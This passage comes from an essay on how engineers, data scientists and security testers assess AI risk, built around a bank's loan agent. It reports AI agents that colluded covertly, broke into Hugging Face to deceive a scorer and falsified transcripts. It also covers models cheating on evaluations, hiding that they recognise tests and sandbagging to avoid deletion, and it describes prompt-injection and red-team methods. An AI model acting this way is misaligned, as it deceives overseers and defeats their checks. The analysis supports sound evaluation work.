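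Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives a template for building a safety case from an STPA. One branch of the bank's might look like this, with each claim resting on those below it:

1. The agent is safe to use for personal loans at this bank.
2. The bank does not lose money through wrong payments.
3. The bank never pays out more on a loan than it approved.
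4. The agent's payment instructions cannot cause an overpayment.
5. A repeated instruction cannot cause one.
6. Lost confirmations, duplicate agents and payments by hand cannot lead to a second payment.
7. Engineers interrupted test payments at every stage, and no customer account received the money twice.

A reader can accept most of this reasoning and still dispute one step, for example by asking whether the tests included manual payments. If the bank replaces its payment system, the staff can also see which claims need new evidence. An accountant's opinion on the sign-off contains no such chain of reasoning from the control to the harm it should prevent.

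The argument is weakest at the step from one level to the next, because it holds only if the analyst has listed every loss, hazard and cause that matters. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes omissions less likely, but no method can prove that a list is complete. A safety case can also become a justification for a decision already made. Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe.

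Other templates rely on different evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 template based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks and a 2025 example about safeguards against misuse. Companies were slower than researchers to produce safety cases. As of January 2025, frontier AI companies had yet to publish their first, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Mylius found that companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

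### Why engineers say the work is theirs

Engineers argue that other people already use their methods, often badly. Khlaaf objects to AI researchers who analyze models with techniques meant for finding faults in hardware components, and to those who use security methods to look for harms that involve no attacker. Khlaaf would start from the system and its "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the loan agent, these might be personal loans up to a certain amount, documents in two languages, and an employee available to sign off. Khlaaf notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that nobody certifies generic vehicles.

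Khlaaf wrote the paper at Trail of Bits, a security firm that was launching a practice in AI risk assessment and assurance (Trail of Bits, *We need a new way to measure AI security*, 2023). The firm therefore stood to gain from the argument, but that does not make the criticism of hardware methods wrong.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a similar complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. Dobbe says the report focuses on technical fixes and that people in the field mistake the reliability of a model for safety. Dobbe's remedy is not a claim for engineers alone, since system safety also covers management, law and the behaviour of operators. But it would fit everyone else's findings into the engineers' framework, a strategy consistent with Abbott's account of how occupations compete. A "loss" in STPA can be a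 death, a leak of private data or damage to a reputation, so a hazard analyst can claim to analyse almost anything.

Product-testing bodies have a more practical claim. The German TÜV organisations grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and they now test products such as cars, lifts and medical devices. In 2023 several of them founded a joint company, TÜV AI.Lab, to develop ways of testing AI. The TÜV organisations have laboratories, inspectors and a name the German public knows, and some already act as notified bodies, which carry out product checks required by EU law. They also earn fees from testing, so they benefit when a law makes it compulsory. However, few AI systems come with a figure to test against, equivalent to the pressure a boiler has to withstand.

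### Failure rates and open-ended uses

Older methods of hazard analysis combine the failure rates of components. Suppose the payment system times out on one loan in 1,000, the money has already gone in half of those cases, and the agent always sends the instruction again. The share of loans that the bank pays twice is then:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/2,000

The bank can get the first two figures from its logs. The third depends on how the model responds to a missing confirmation, and a new version of the model or a reworded prompt could change it. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same from one loan to the next. But on a busy day, repeated instructions add to the load on the payment system, which causes more timeouts and therefore more repeated instructions.

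Khlaaf explains why this problem is worse for AI than for other software. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of faults in its design. Engineers therefore build critical software with stricter methods, such as mathematical proofs that the code does what it should. Many of those methods do not work on machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers also cannot easily say how much risk to tolerate from failures nobody has seen before.

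The engineers' reply is that hazard analysis does not need failure rates. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that nobody can predict the likelihood of accidents accurately even for conventional systems, since designs and uses change. The handbook has an example from aviation. A manufacturer estimated that a type of aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, and two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson would judge the strength of the controls instead, and suggests this ranking, from strongest to weakest:

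1. The design eliminates the cause.
2. The design makes the cause less common.
3. Staff or software detect the problem and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

The loan reference number belongs in the first category if every payment goes through it. The accountant's daily reconciliation belongs in the third, because it finds the second payment after the money has left. The reference number is the better control, and we can judge this without knowing how often the agent repeats an instruction.

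Leveson supports the argument with two military cases. The official safety assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter dismissed certain failures as improbable, and an STPA found realistic ways for all of them to happen. In the other case, the operators of a new naval vessel ignored the STPA, and within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like a scenario the analysis had identified. Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, calls this evidence anecdotal. The ranking also omits whether the risk that remains after all the controls is small enough to accept, which the bank's managers need to know.

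The reply is weaker on the problem of unknown operating conditions. An analyst can list the unsafe instructions of an agent that pays loans for a bank. But a general-purpose model might write code and then give medical advice, and Doshi and colleagues concede that precise safety requirements are hard to state for agents with such a wide scope and limit their method to agents with a specific task. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use, which is feasible for the bank but leaves the developer of a general-purpose model with more uses than anybody could assess. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

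*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes constraints for frontier models. One is that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities of the model in use. If the model outgrows them, the company must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This constraint is sensible and doesn't require knowing a failure rate, but it is useless unless somebody can measure the model's capabilities.

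### Trials on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out the most detailed of the trials discussed here. They applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met monthly for eight months with two researchers, one of whom was developing such algorithms. For the image generators, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

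The basic steps worked on all three, but some needed adapting. The sepsis model was supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital required them to act on its alarms, the model would in effect control them. Similarly, the bank's agent could end up making the decision, with a hurried employee confirming it at sign-off. Rismani and colleagues also found a type of cause that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do without matching changes to its safeguards. They had to narrow the analysis of the image generators to producing and publishing a particular storyboard, because "use of the demo" was too vague to analyse.

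The study shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards in AI systems. It doesn't show that STPA finds more hazards than other methods would, because nobody analyzed the same three systems with another method, and the lead author did most of the analysis. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons on conventional systems, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. But they wrote the STPA handbook, so an independent comparison on AI systems would be more persuasive.

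People also disagree about how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less of both than older methods, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, a poor fit for rapid development and beyond the expertise of many developers. Both could be right, since many AI developers use no systematic method, so STPA would add to their work rather than replace an older method. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

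Mylius also expects language models to take over some of the work, which would create another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and found hazards in the tool, such as sending out a report with unresolved errors.

The choice of losses is harder to automate. The handbook allows managers, regulators or customers to define them. If the bank's managers choose the losses, they will probably include money paid twice and may well omit applicants the agent wrongly refused. Accountants face the same problem when a client chooses the criteria. Rismani and colleagues recommend using published lists of harms and consulting the people affected, which brings other occupations into the first step of the engineers' method.

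### A named engineer

Licensing gives engineers another argument. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must approve the plans for works such as public bridges, and can lose the licence for approving a bad design. An identifiable person is therefore responsible for the bridge and has a personal reason to resist an employer who wants to cut corners. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes a similar system for AI. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would develop technical standards and police its own members.

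The precedent in software is discouraging. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than a hundred people had taken it. Most software developers did not need a licence, so few had a reason to sit the exam. A law could change that by reserving the work for licence holders, but it would also have to specify what they need to know. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought licensing was premature. Khlaaf's point about machine learning makes that objection harder to answer for AI, since an engineer cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design the way a bridge engineer can calculate a load.

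A licence would make more sense for the parts around the model. An engineer could reasonably sign a statement that the bank's payment system will not pay the same loan twice, whatever the agent does, while refusing to vouch for every decision the agent makes about applicants. But the engineer who signed would be the person responsible for the design, so the bank would still need somebody else to check it.

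## Data scientists and the measurement of model behaviour

An engineer who vouches for the payment system but not for the agent's decisions has not covered the third fault, which is that the agent approves applicants from one group less often than applicants from another. Each refusal may look reasonable to the employee who reads it. The gap appears only when somebody compares the groups' approval rates over many decisions.

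Data scientists generally treat a risk as a quantity, such as a gap in approval rates or the share of tasks on which a model cheats. They estimate it, with a margin of error, from records of the model's inputs and outputs. Their estimates can also help other occupations. The engineers' failure-rate calculation depended on how often the agent repeats an instruction after a timeout, which a data scientist could estimate by simulating a thousand timeouts and counting the repeats. The bank would need a new count for each version of the model.

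### The impact ratio

The best-known number in American bias audits is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the loan agent approves 45% of applicants in one group and 60% in the other, the ratio for the first group is:

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

Auditors often compare the result with 0.8 because of a US guideline called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. It also comes from hiring, so a bank that applies it to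 loans is using a threshold developed for another field.

At 0.75 the loan agent falls below the guideline, but a different set of applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to find the margin of error is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately:

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

Here p is a group's approval rate and n its number of applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error is √(0.55/45 + 0.40/60) ≈ 0.137. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% range of 0.57 to 0.98, so the true ratio could easily be above 0.8. Larger groups narrow the range:

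| Applicants in each group | Observed ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

The bank would need about 1,750 applicants in each group before the whole range fell below 0.8. Small samples can also make an even-handed agent look biased. If the agent approves 60% of both groups in the long run and an auditor looks at 50 applicants from each, there is about a one in six chance that the lower approval rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one.

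The ratio does not show what caused a gap. Suppose the agent approves 70% of applications for home repairs and 30% of applications to pay off other debts, regardless of the applicant's group. If three-quarters of one group's applications are for repairs, the agent approves 60% of that group's applications overall. If three-eighths of the other group's applications are for repairs, it approves 45%. The impact ratio is then 0.75 overall but 1 within each type of loan. A data scientist can find this pattern by splitting the data by loan type, but cannot determine from the data whether the bank has a good enough reason to refuse so many debt loans.

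### New York City's bias audits

New York City made this calculation a legal requirement with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

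The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to fix a biased tool or stop using it. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply.

Local Law 144 specifies the statistics for an audit and requires the auditor to be independent, but it does not require any particular training. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

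Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors behind 44 published reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under New York's law. Seven had a background in data science, and the others came from law, labour economics, software engineering, occupational psychology or ethics. The management consulting firms that sold audits under the EU's Digital Services Act were not doing any in New York at the time. This may be because the EU law requires auditors to give reasonable assurance on a long list of obligations, while New York's requires them to produce a table of ratios.

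The interviewees disagreed about what made somebody a legitimate auditor. One cited expertise in social statistics, and others cited software engineering, human resources or occupational psychology. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, an assurance standard used by accountants. Some auditors helped clients fix the problems they found, which others thought incompatible with independence. Two interviewees whose companies prepared clients for audits refused to call themselves auditors. Some employers had used another of their own departments to do the audit, which they considered independent.

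The arithmetic was easier than getting reliable data. Vendors of hiring tools held much of the data and were often reluctant to release it, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One client had no record of applicants' gender, so it assumed the same even split as in the national population. Others believed that their tools could not be biased if they collected no data on gender or ethnicity. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the official guidance hardly mentions sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results".

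Software can do the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. On Abbott's account, this should worry anyone hoping to build a profession on bias audits, because a client who can get the answer from a program has little need of a professional. Choosing which data to include takes judgement, but the law gives auditors little guidance on this and nobody routinely checks their choices.

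### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that employers must give candidates. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the remaining employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves, sometimes with a lawyer's help, whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, or may have chosen not to post a bad result.

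Most of the published impact ratios looked good, with 96% of those in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53%. Neither finding is strong evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results had a reason to keep them private.

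Some of the audits could not support any conclusion. The rules allow made-up "test data" when real data are too scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number function. In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants.

Their method for showing the effect of missing data also works for the loan agent. Suppose the bank knows of 1,000 applicants in the less-approved group, of whom the agent approved 450, and another 200 applicants did not state their group. If all 200 belonged to this group and the agent refused them all, the group's approval rate would be 450 out of 1,200, or 37.5%. If the agent approved them all, it would be 650 out of 1,200, or 54.2%. The other group's approval rate is 60%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90.

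By the same worst-case reasoning, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If applicants with missing demographic data divide among the groups as the others do, the figure drops to 28%, which is probably more realistic but still high. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. An accountant would probably have objected sooner, since accountants learn to check whether a list is complete before they sample from it.

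The city's enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations, so it was judging statistical work without using the expertise available to it. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

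DLA Piper, a law firm, suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing bias audits. If many do, lawyers will supervise data scientists' work in New York, even though the law there requires only statistics.

### Evaluators of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so their evaluators have to decide what to measure. The best-known evaluators include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

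The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has reported on research into more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading systems before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Evaluators also study what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's methods for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

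A model may score low on a test of ability because it cannot do the task or because it is hiding that it can. METR had to deal with this ambiguity when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release to see whether that model, or others soon to follow, might cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on the results. In the first, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. In the second, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The second check resembles the accountants' inquiry and has the same weakness, since it relies on the company to answer truthfully.

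Access is a constant difficulty, especially for third-party auditors. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, note that auditors without a contract can choose their own questions but struggle to get information and are vulnerable to retaliation. METR falls between a second-party and a third-party auditor, because it takes no payment from companies for assessing them but works inside them by agreement.

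### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

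OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they started looking for ways to deceive it.

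METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were worried about.

A review of documents could have established that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and that the agents were supposed to be isolated. It could not have shown that the agents were communicating with each other, or that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Their motive matters for prevention, because a company that believed its agents were trying to get the answers would protect the answers, and these agents would still have targeted the scorer.

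Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but they undermine any audit that relies on logs an agent can alter. If the loan agent could alter the bank's approval log, an accountant could not rely on it. Confirmation from an outside payment company would still be useful, because the agent could not edit that company's records as easily.

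METR also tested its own evidence by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the action that had written it. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so they captured only slightly more than 90% of that activity. Other figures were less reliable. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but some earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted other kinds of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. The 7% figure for falsified transcripts came from an AI classifier that missed several known cases, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

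OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, the day before this agreement, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, the most serious incidents and had named the origin of agents' motives in training as a central question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the public has to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page account for events before and after the period METR could investigate. METR neither saw that account before publication nor checked its claims.

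OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. The model behind about 95% of the agents was unavailable for experiments. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

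One LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI controls whether METR gets access next time. Another thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. METR acknowledges that its investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An accountant's client has similar power, as X showed when it replaced FTI, but accountants have professional rules about what they may leave out.

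OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, while METR and Redwood assessed how the models behaved. This looks like an early case of what Abbott called a division of labour, although OpenAI decided how to divide the work.

### Chosen tasks and models that recognise tests

Evaluators measure behaviour on tasks that somebody has chosen. Suppose a data scientist runs 1,000 simulated applications through the loan agent and sees no serious error. The accountants' formula for a clean sample puts the error rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In a year with 100,000 applications, that could mean up to 300 serious errors. The limit holds only if the simulated applications resemble the real ones. They are unlikely to include the applicant who hides an instruction in a document unless somebody thought of that trick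 beforehand.

Bias audits can also miss harms they were not designed to measure. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and that much of the work is guided by established ratios. Its own study samples everyday activities instead. New York's table omits age and disability, so an auditor can complete it perfectly without noticing that a tool rejects older applicants. Birhane and colleagues treat discovering harms as a separate stage before measurement, and data scientists have no special claim to that stage.

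Tests can be faulty. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation, making it impossible to solve. The model under test tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. When a model cheats undetected, its score no longer measures the ability the test is meant to measure, which social scientists call a failure of construct validity. AISI monitors for cheating but treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

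Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators therefore cannot solve the problem by discarding the tests in which a model mentions its suspicion.

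Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. If it does, however, the effect on a measurement can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will observe a rate of:

20% × 1% = 0.2%

If a model misbehaved one-fifth as often when it recognised a test, an evaluator running 1,000 tests would expect to see two cases of misbehaviour instead of ten. The evaluator cannot correct the result by multiplying by five, because nobody knows how much a given model changes its behaviour. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to detect as models improve, since more capable models will probably be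 better at concealing what they have noticed.

One response is to measure real use as well. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. The bank can calculate its impact ratio from decisions about real applicants, so it matters much less whether the agent can spot a test. But by the time the bank has the 1,750 applicants per group it needs for a firm answer, the agent will have refused more than 900 people in the less-approved group.

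## Security testers and the search for attacks

A data scientist who simulates ordinary loan applications will probably never produce the fourth fault, the hidden instruction in an applicant's document, because the applicant put it there on purpose. Security testers assume that somebody wants the system to fail, and they prove a weakness by making it fail. An accountant might report that the bank does not screen uploaded documents, whereas a tester hands over a document and the record of a payment it triggered. Managers can argue about how much a missing control matters, but it is harder for them to dismiss a payment the bank should never have made.

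Testers call the search for attacks red teaming, a practice that began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified systems, and civilian computer security later took up the practice. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, building on teams it already had. By October 2024 the AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

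### From scope to retest

An engagement begins with an agreed scope, in which the bank states in writing which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they must leave alone. The bank would probably give the testers a copy of the loan agent that pays out pretend money. That protects customers, but if the copy uses a simplified payment system, the testers learn nothing about the real one's weaknesses.

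The testers then draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and to what end. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack into five parts. For the hidden instruction, these might be:

| Part | At the bank |
|---|---|
| System | The agent, the upload page and the payment system |
| Actor | An applicant who wants a loan the bank would refuse |
| Method | An instruction placed in an uploaded document |
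| Weakness | The agent does not reliably tell the bank's instructions from a document's contents |
| Impact | The bank pays out a loan it should have refused |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the impact first and working backwards, much as a hazard analysis starts from losses. The weakness in the table is common to language models, which receive both instructions and documents as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted material might produce any output.

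During the attempts, testers watch how the system responds and adapt. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an AI agent that rejected a request and later gave way when the attacker claimed to have authorisation, so a first refusal is weak evidence that an attack will fail. Testers also need to decide beforehand what counts as success. In a *GreyZone* test of a banking assistant, the assistant selected a payee nobody had authorised and asked for confirmation, but the test required a completed transaction as proof. Under that rule, an attack on a large loan fails if an employee refuses to sign off. The bank should still want to know that the agent was ready to pay, because the employee sign-off lapsed for part of the year.

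Each successful attack becomes a "finding" with a severity rating. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform where each finding includes the input that worked, the system's response, a link to the whole conversation and a rating from "info" to "critical". The platform calculates the rating from how fully the system complied and the category of harm the attacker sought. A bank would also want to know how often an attacker could repeat the attack. If it works once on a loan of $2,000, the bank can absorb the loss, but a fraudster who repeats it with 500 stolen identities could take $1 million.

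The bank's own staff usually make the repairs, just as Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the remedies to the product teams. The bank's staff could scan uploads for suspicious text. A stronger remedy would limit what a document can influence, for instance by copying only the income figure from a payslip into a fixed form and letting ordinary software apply the lending rules. An applicant could still forge the figure, but could no longer give the agent instructions.

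Finally, the testers try again. If they only reuse the original document, they learn only whether the bank has blocked it. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of planted instructions, compared three defences. The defence that most reduced the attackers' success rate removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. Microsoft therefore alternates testing and repair over several rounds. Its testers aim to make attacks unprofitable, since they do not expect to make them impossible. The bank's limit on small loans also helps make attacks unprofitable.

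### When no attack works

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the repaired agent and all fail. The accountants' sampling formula would put the success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. But the formula works only for a random sample, and nobody can draw one from the attacks that people will try next year. Testers try the methods they know or can invent in the time they have, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Anyone who finds a method that works will use it again and perhaps sell it, so a weakness that none of the 300 attempts touched could account for every successful attack on the bank.

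*AutoPI* illustrates how much results depend on which attacks are tried. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker, which adapted its approach over 150 attempts, in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a single family of techniques, the same model withstood it in only 36%, so the general search had missed successful attacks even within that family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that results depend on who is on the team, their instructions and the number of rounds.

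Poor record-keeping can make a clean result look stronger than it is. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), most testing software silently counts an attempt as a failed attack when it could not score the attempt, for example because the call ended in an error. If 60 of the bank's 300 attempts ended that way, the testers have 240 failed attacks and 60 unknowns. *Agentic Security* recommends reporting the unknowns separately and notes that the miscounting tends to hide the most severe findings.

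A clean result is still worth something, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Take a fixed set of 520 test prompts and two possible models, one that produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 and another that does so half as often. The chance of a clean sheet is:

- worse model: 0.999^520 ≈ 59%
- better model: 0.9995^520 ≈ 77%

A test that finds no harmful outputs is therefore only weak evidence that the bank has the better model, and a single harmful output would be somewhat stronger evidence that it has the worse one. For common harms, a test with no failures is the stronger evidence. If the worse model fails on 1 prompt in 100, a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one, because the worse model would be expected to fail.

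Kaur's calculation also supports skilled testers. A team might break into a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. It would then fail against the safe system nine times as often as against the dangerous one, so one failed campaign would multiply the odds that a system is safe rather than dangerous by nine. A set of prompts aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 clean results to match that. A team that breaks into safe and dangerous systems equally often provides no evidence either way, however high its success rate.

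Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and a bank hiring testers will rarely know the real figures. It could estimate the first figure by planting several known weaknesses in a copy of the agent and counting how many the testers find, but the estimate would apply only to weaknesses like those the bank thought to plant.

### The UK's Zero Energy range

Security testers also build cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, which others use to measure what an AI model could do to a computer network. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, its results from its hardest range so far. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and a model had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

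AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted weak path, so they tested whether a model could find what the designers had put there. Zero Energy has no planted path. A model has to find an opening the designers overlooked, so the result means little unless the designers are good at defending networks. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A data scientist could calculate the success rates but would struggle to judge whether the network was a fair test.

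| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an older, weakly defended range. AISI recorded success in 3 of the model's 10 attempts.

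Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main reservations about the results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection but no people responding to the attack. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which gave them an easier start than AISI intended. Specialists had spent months securing the network and still left this opening, which illustrates the limits of expert review.

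The successes are firmer evidence than the failures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not succeed with the tools and budget it had, and AISI notes that better tools, more money or a human guide could improve a model's results.

Private firms run similar assessments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the share of the security firm's challenges that two OpenAI models solved:

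| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
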